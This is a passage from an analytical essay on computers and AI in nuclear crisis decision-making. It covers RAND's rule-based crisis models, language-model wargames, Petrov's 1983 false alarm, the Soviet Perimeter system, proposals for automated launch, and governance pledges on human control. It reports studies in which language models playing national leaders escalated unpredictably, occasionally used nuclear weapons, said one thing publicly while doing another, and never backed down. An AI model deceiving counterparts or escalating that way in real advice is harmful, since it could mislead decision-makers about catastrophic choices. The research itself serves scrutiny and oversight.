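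The remaining proposal was to improve the decisions themselves through education, war games and better staff procedures. Davis thought models could also help designers anticipate dangerous beliefs and prepare displays to counter them. One display might remind a president that even a first strike could not limit the damage enough for the country to survive, a point Davis wanted planners to repeat constantly.

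### Models without data

A sceptic can reply that such a program only returns what its programmers put in. If RAND's analysts program Ivan to frighten easily, Ivan will strike, and the result is evidence of what the analysts believe about Soviet leaders, not of how those leaders would act.

Davis accepted much of this. *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation* (Davis 1988) described the field as having no body of acknowledged experts and no experimental data. Davis and colleagues had noted two years earlier that there had been very few superpower crises, and no superpower wars, against which to check a rule. The 1989 study stated that nobody could validate such models empirically. Davis valued them because they forced people to spell out their assumptions. Two specialists who seem to disagree about whether Moscow would use nuclear weapons may find,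 when they have to write the rule down, that they agree about what Moscow would do in a given situation and differ only on how plausible the situation is.

That is a good defence of the models as an aid to argument, but not as a source of predictions. Mallery (1994), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a paper first presented in 1988, reviewed existing AI models of foreign-policy decisions and found none ready for practical use. One problem Mallery listed was equifinality, meaning that different processes can lead to the same result. A model may reproduce every decision a leader made in one crisis for the wrong reasons, and then mispredict the leader's decisions in the next.

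Mallery thought that this research held substantial promise, but called the use of AI in critical areas of national defence "ill-advised". For the time being, the paper recommended better office software to file, index and find information, so that officials had more time to think. Mallery's caution is consistent with researchers using Davis's models in a seminar, but harder to reconcile with the hope that the models might improve the information given to leaders in a real nuclear crisis, when nobody would have time to go through their rules.

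### Language models as leaders

Researchers have recently returned to automated crisis games using large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text, so nobody has to write an Ivan rule by rule. In an early experiment, Schneider (2024) found in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The simulated crisis lasted 14 days, and the models chose from 27 preset actions ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). That paper also cites a comparison in which one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the choice of model can matter a lot.

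Kenneth Payne ran a more elaborate experiment for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the opposing leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in crises over issues such as scarce resources, disputed territory or a crumbling alliance. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne 2026) explains that a model could announce its intentions publicly and then do something else. It could also remember its opponent's earlier actions, especially those that had come as a shock. The models produced about 760,000 words of reasoning, more than *War and Peace* and the *Iliad* combined.

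The models rarely launched an all-out nuclear attack, but the taboo against using nuclear weapons did not restrain them. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. When both sides' threats were highly credible, the conflict sped up, which is the opposite of what deterrence is meant to achieve. No model ever gave way or withdrew, and under acute pressure they at most reduced the level of violence.

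Nobody can say why the models behave this way, which makes the results hard to interpret. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own game in which AI players represented two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute, and concluded that the source of the escalation was still unknown. It might be the training text, which may underrepresent crises that end quietly because they make poor stories, or it might be the instructions or the design of the game. Davis's models had the advantage that an analyst who saw an Ivan strike could look up the rule responsible, whereas a language model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice.

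Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that in an open-ended game, a language model may determine both what a leader attempts and what happens as a result, so its tendencies can shape the whole simulated world. RAND had separated these jobs by having the Force Agent simulate the fighting. Matlin argues that nobody should use such games to guide planning or crisis response without a safety case that outsiders can audit, and that their proper use for now is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

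Payne's results are much better evidence about the models than about presidents, because the simulated leaders had no country to lose and were not afraid of dying. But a government considering one of these models as an adviser would want to know that it had never backed down. Other researchers are testing the advice directly. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a set of nuclear-policy questions that the company developed with the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, to test leading models. The company says that AI should not make nuclear decisions.

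## Where the two cases part, and what later evidence shows

The hopeful and worrying uses of computers in Din's book are hard to separate because the same software can serve both. A program that detects a new missile silo for a treaty inspector could also detect a launch for a warning officer, and a model that compares a president's options in a seminar could rank them during an attack. When SIPRI returned to the subject in 2019, much more was known about what had gone wrong on the Soviet side.

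### Petrov's doubt

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported the launch of an American ICBM, then four more. The warning system, called Oko, was partly automated and had entered service only recently. Petrov had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with five missiles, the ground radars did not confirm the launches, and he did not fully trust the new system. He judged the report to be a computer error and did not pass it on as an attack. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' false alarm.

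The incident became public only in the 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defence, described it in his memoirs. The volume's Western contributors could not have read about it in 1987, and the Soviet contributors had probably not heard of it.

Petrov's decision supports the people who trusted human judgement, because an officer corrected the machine in time. But the alarm was fairly easy to doubt. A fault that showed 500 missiles would have looked much more like the attack Soviet officers expected. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that a report from Petrov could have led Soviet leaders to order immediate retaliation. That is the worst case, since Petrov's superiors could also have doubted the warning.

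They also worry that the next person in Petrov's position might believe the computer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, is likely to be worse when the machine has a good record. Petrov's system was new and had given him reasons to distrust it, but an officer who had seen a system get everything right for ten years would have fewer reasons for doubt.

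A more reliable system is therefore not necessarily safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unreliable system gives one false alarm a year and officers believe 1 in 100 of them. They would act on a false alarm about once a century. Engineers then improve the system until it gives a false alarm only once in 20 years, but officers now believe half of them. They would act on one about every 40 years, two and a half times as often as before. With different numbers the improvement would reduce the risk, so the argument shows only that reliability and human scepticism have to be measured together.

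Experience with AI also seems to matter. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in 2024 in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with advice from a person or a machine. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The task was part of a survey and had no military consequences, but the result suggests that a short training course could leave an officer more trusting of AI than no course at all.

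SIPRI's most recent study of the subject, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), describes difficulties that the officers of 1980 did not face. Su, Wan and colleagues point out that it is often hard to tell how a modern AI system reached its conclusion, and that there have been too few nuclear crises to train one well. They also fear that people will gradually mistake a program's suggestions for their own judgement. An officer who did so would sincerely report having checked a warning, even if they had only accepted the program's assessment.

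Still, unaided people are not reliable. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, Rautenbach (2022) argues that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, when they are most dangerous. But Rautenbach thinks machine learning could also raise the chance of nuclear use "subtly and without warning" if designers fail to deal with its limitations.

### More time, or less

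The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders longer to think. Su and colleagues explain that if software sorts through satellite and radar data in seconds, officers may recognise an attack sooner and have more of the missiles' flight time left to decide what to do. Vincent Boulanin, who edited SIPRI's 2019 collection on AI and nuclear risk, also thought machine learning could improve detection and help analysts compare evidence from different sources.

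In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders planned to bomb and invade the island without this evidence that warheads were probably there. In *Whither Skynet?*, O’Brien (2019) uses the case to argue that software that connects such clues would be invaluable in a crisis. It is a good example, but the analysts had days or weeks, so their work was closer to Orhaug's treaty monitoring than to Petrov's night shift.

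The minutes that automation saves would not necessarily give leaders more time to decide. A country whose enemy's missiles take 12 minutes to arrive, for example, might need eight minutes to detect and assess an attack and five to transmit an order. It could not launch on warning, so it would have to build forces that can survive a first strike. If new software cut detection and assessment to three minutes, launch on warning would become possible. Under the old policy, leaders would gain five minutes of warning and could still wait until after the attack to respond, but if the government switched to launch on warning, they would have four minutes to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

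SIPRI (2019) included a chapter by John Borrie on the lessons of Cold War automation. Su and colleagues cite the chapter for the point that more automation in warning and command could make inadvertent nuclear use more likely. SIPRI's 2020 report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, added that the mere belief that a rival is ahead in AI could be destabilising. A country that believes, even wrongly, that its rival's AI can find its submarines or mobile missiles may doubt that enough of them would survive an attack, and be more tempted to fire first.

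Su and colleagues examined how this affects the choices governments face. A worried country might adopt launch on warning, or it might make its weapons harder to find. A 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued for the second course, with the United States putting some ICBMs on road-mobile launchers in case AI and better sensors exposed its submarines. Mobile missiles are expensive, but unlike faster computers, they do not shorten anyone's deliberation.

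Leaders in South Asia may have very little time to deliberate. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to automate more of its response. Yet even perfect software could hardly make a considered decision possible in 45 seconds, and Pakistan would be safer if it did not have to decide before the missile landed.

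There is little evidence that AI has already led to faster postures. Su and colleagues found that nuclear-armed states seem to be holding on to launch on warning more firmly than before, and they quote a retired Chinese missile officer, Yang Chengjun, who said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. But they mostly document motives, and they say that nobody has directly tied AI to these efforts. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, accepts that AI could make early warning faster and better, but finds it hard to see why anyone would want to fight a nuclear war at machine speed.

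### The Dead Hand

The Soviet Union went furthest in automating retaliation. In the 1980s it built Perimeter, a system Western writers often call "Dead Hand", so that its forces could strike back even if an American attack killed its leaders.

Perimeter stayed off until the Soviet leaders activated it, which they would do only if they feared losing control of their forces. Once on, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, the system used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. A lost link was taken to mean that the leaders were dead, and the system passed the authority to launch to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Command rockets could then fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

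People therefore remained at both ends of the system, though accounts differ on how much the person in the bunker had left to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system semi-autonomous, while David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes it as "ultrafast and automated" once the leaders had given the order.

Perimeter could have made a crisis safer. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning did not have to fire at once for fear of dying before giving the order. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait to see whether anything exploded. Arbatov and Savelyev had wanted leaders to have that kind of patience, although they opposed the advance delegation that made it possible here. The danger was that an accidental nuclear explosion might coincide with a broken communications link, in which case the decision to launch would have depended on one official in a bunker. Moscow also kept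 the system secret, so it could not deter an enemy who did not know about it, though it could still reassure Soviet leaders. Bruce Blair, the former launch control officer, described it publicly in 1993.

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American counterpart in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article on the website of Air University, the US Air Force's centre for military education. They worried that a president would soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Even a submarine-launched ballistic missile had left about 15 minutes, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave only six.

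They considered three other options. The United States could build forces able to absorb a first strike, but this meant accepting many American deaths. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming, which they thought contrary to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to put them under the same pressure and push them to negotiate, but this would fail if one nuclear power refused to take part. Their fourth option was a command system based on AI. The president would decide in advance how to respond to various attacks, and the system would detect an attack, choose among the approved responses and direct the launch. They admitted that AI had failed many times and that nobody could train a system on repeated nuclear wars. They cared less about which option Washington chose than about getting it to address the problem.

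The title is misleading, because Lowther and McGiffin's system would be considerably more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions, which shake the ground and spread radiation. Sunlight on clouds could fool a satellite but could not produce those effects. Lowther and McGiffin's system would act on its own assessment of missiles still in the air, so it would launch on warning with no person to question the warning.

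In a reply published the following month, O'Brien denied that the threat had changed much. Russia's new Avangard glide vehicle is hard to track, but over a long distance it is slower than an ordinary ICBM and so gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo could not reach the Strategic Command headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles off the American coast were a real problem, but the United States had faced it for decades, and some missile submarines would always be at sea to retaliate.

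O'Brien also doubted that the system would work. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player always knows where the pieces are. In a war, the enemy would feed false data to American sensors and destroy the satellites and communications links that the system relied on. If designers made the system cautious enough to ignore such disruption, it would lose the speed that was supposed to justify it. O'Brien preferred cheaper ways to gain time, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that could refuel in flight.

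The reply is persuasive about long-range weapons but less so about a cruise missile fired from close to Washington, which might leave only six minutes. Even in that case, the better remedy is to make sure somebody with authority survives. Few specialists have gone as far as Lowther and McGiffin. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argued in 2021 that AI could strengthen nuclear stability, still wrote that "we cannot outsource nuclear decision-making".

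### A threat that nobody can call off

Perimeter and the American proposal were both meant to deter an attack, but an aggressor might want automation to make its threats convincing. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. Strategists compare such a confrontation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Handing the launch decision to a computer might force the other country to back down in the same way.

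Schwartz and Horowitz tested this on 800 British citizens in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024, and 117 members of the British Parliament in October 2024. All of them read a story set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia and warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. The first warning did not mention nuclear weapons. In the second, Vladimir Putin threatened to use at least one, either by his own decision or through an AI system that would launch automatically when it detected NATO's intervention. The members of Parliament read both versions of the nuclear threat.

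In the first study, people put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of an accidental launch 13 points higher, when the launch was automated than when Putin kept control. The share strongly opposed to defying the threat was 20% with automation, compared with 10.9% without it. Participants in the automated case were told explicitly that a computer would make the final decision. The second study left that statement out. Automation still made the threat more believable, but its effect on people's willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

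The politicians, by contrast, put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the launch was automated, and saw no significant difference in the risk of an accident. Yet they were about 9 points less likely to support defying the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

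Nine points among 117 politicians is about ten people, too few to support much of a conclusion. The story also told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the threat, which removed the hardest part of making one. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a real government would struggle to prove that its system existed, because it could not publish the code without exposing weaknesses and would have good reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest".

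Still, even a modest advantage is troubling, because in this scenario it helps the invader. The experiment measured whether people would give way, but a threat that works nine times out of ten could still end in nuclear war. If both sides automated their launch decisions, neither could back down. Schwartz and Horowitz oppose adopting such systems and want a treaty against automated launch, although they think compliance might be impossible to verify.

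### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. According to Su and colleagues, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea had taken no clear official position by October 2025. The commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, did say in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision was "currently impractical", which is a weaker assurance than saying it would be wrong.

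American policy is broader than the statement with China. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but a later administration can change that policy. A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system, but it did not become law. The defence authorisation act for 2025 did include a statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. This statement protects the execution of a decision better than the steps leading up to it.

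On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution with a wider scope. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, every nuclear-armed state either opposed it or abstained. These are the governments whose agreement matters, though the votes do not show whether they objected to the wider scope.

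The following year brought little progress. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). On 4 December, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep their arsenals under human control. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Su and colleagues report that officials from some non-nuclear governments have worried, in private meetings, that the phrase "human control" makes a nuclear attack sound acceptable as long as a person orders it.

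A promise that a human will make the launch decision covers only the last step of a long process. Suppose that software identifies a missile attack, estimates its size, infers what the enemy wants and recommends one of three responses. A president has four minutes to decide and orders the recommended response. A human has made the decision, but almost everything the president knew about the attack came from the software. Su and colleagues found that governments had not yet specified which earlier steps must remain under human control.

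The Soviet Union had an advisory program of this kind, VRYAN, which assessed the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz, drawing on a 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, explain that Soviet officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. Its biased assessments contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. Arbatov and Savelyev had relied on Western studies which held that this had never happened. VRYAN could not launch anything, so a promise to keep humans in charge of launching would not have applied to it.
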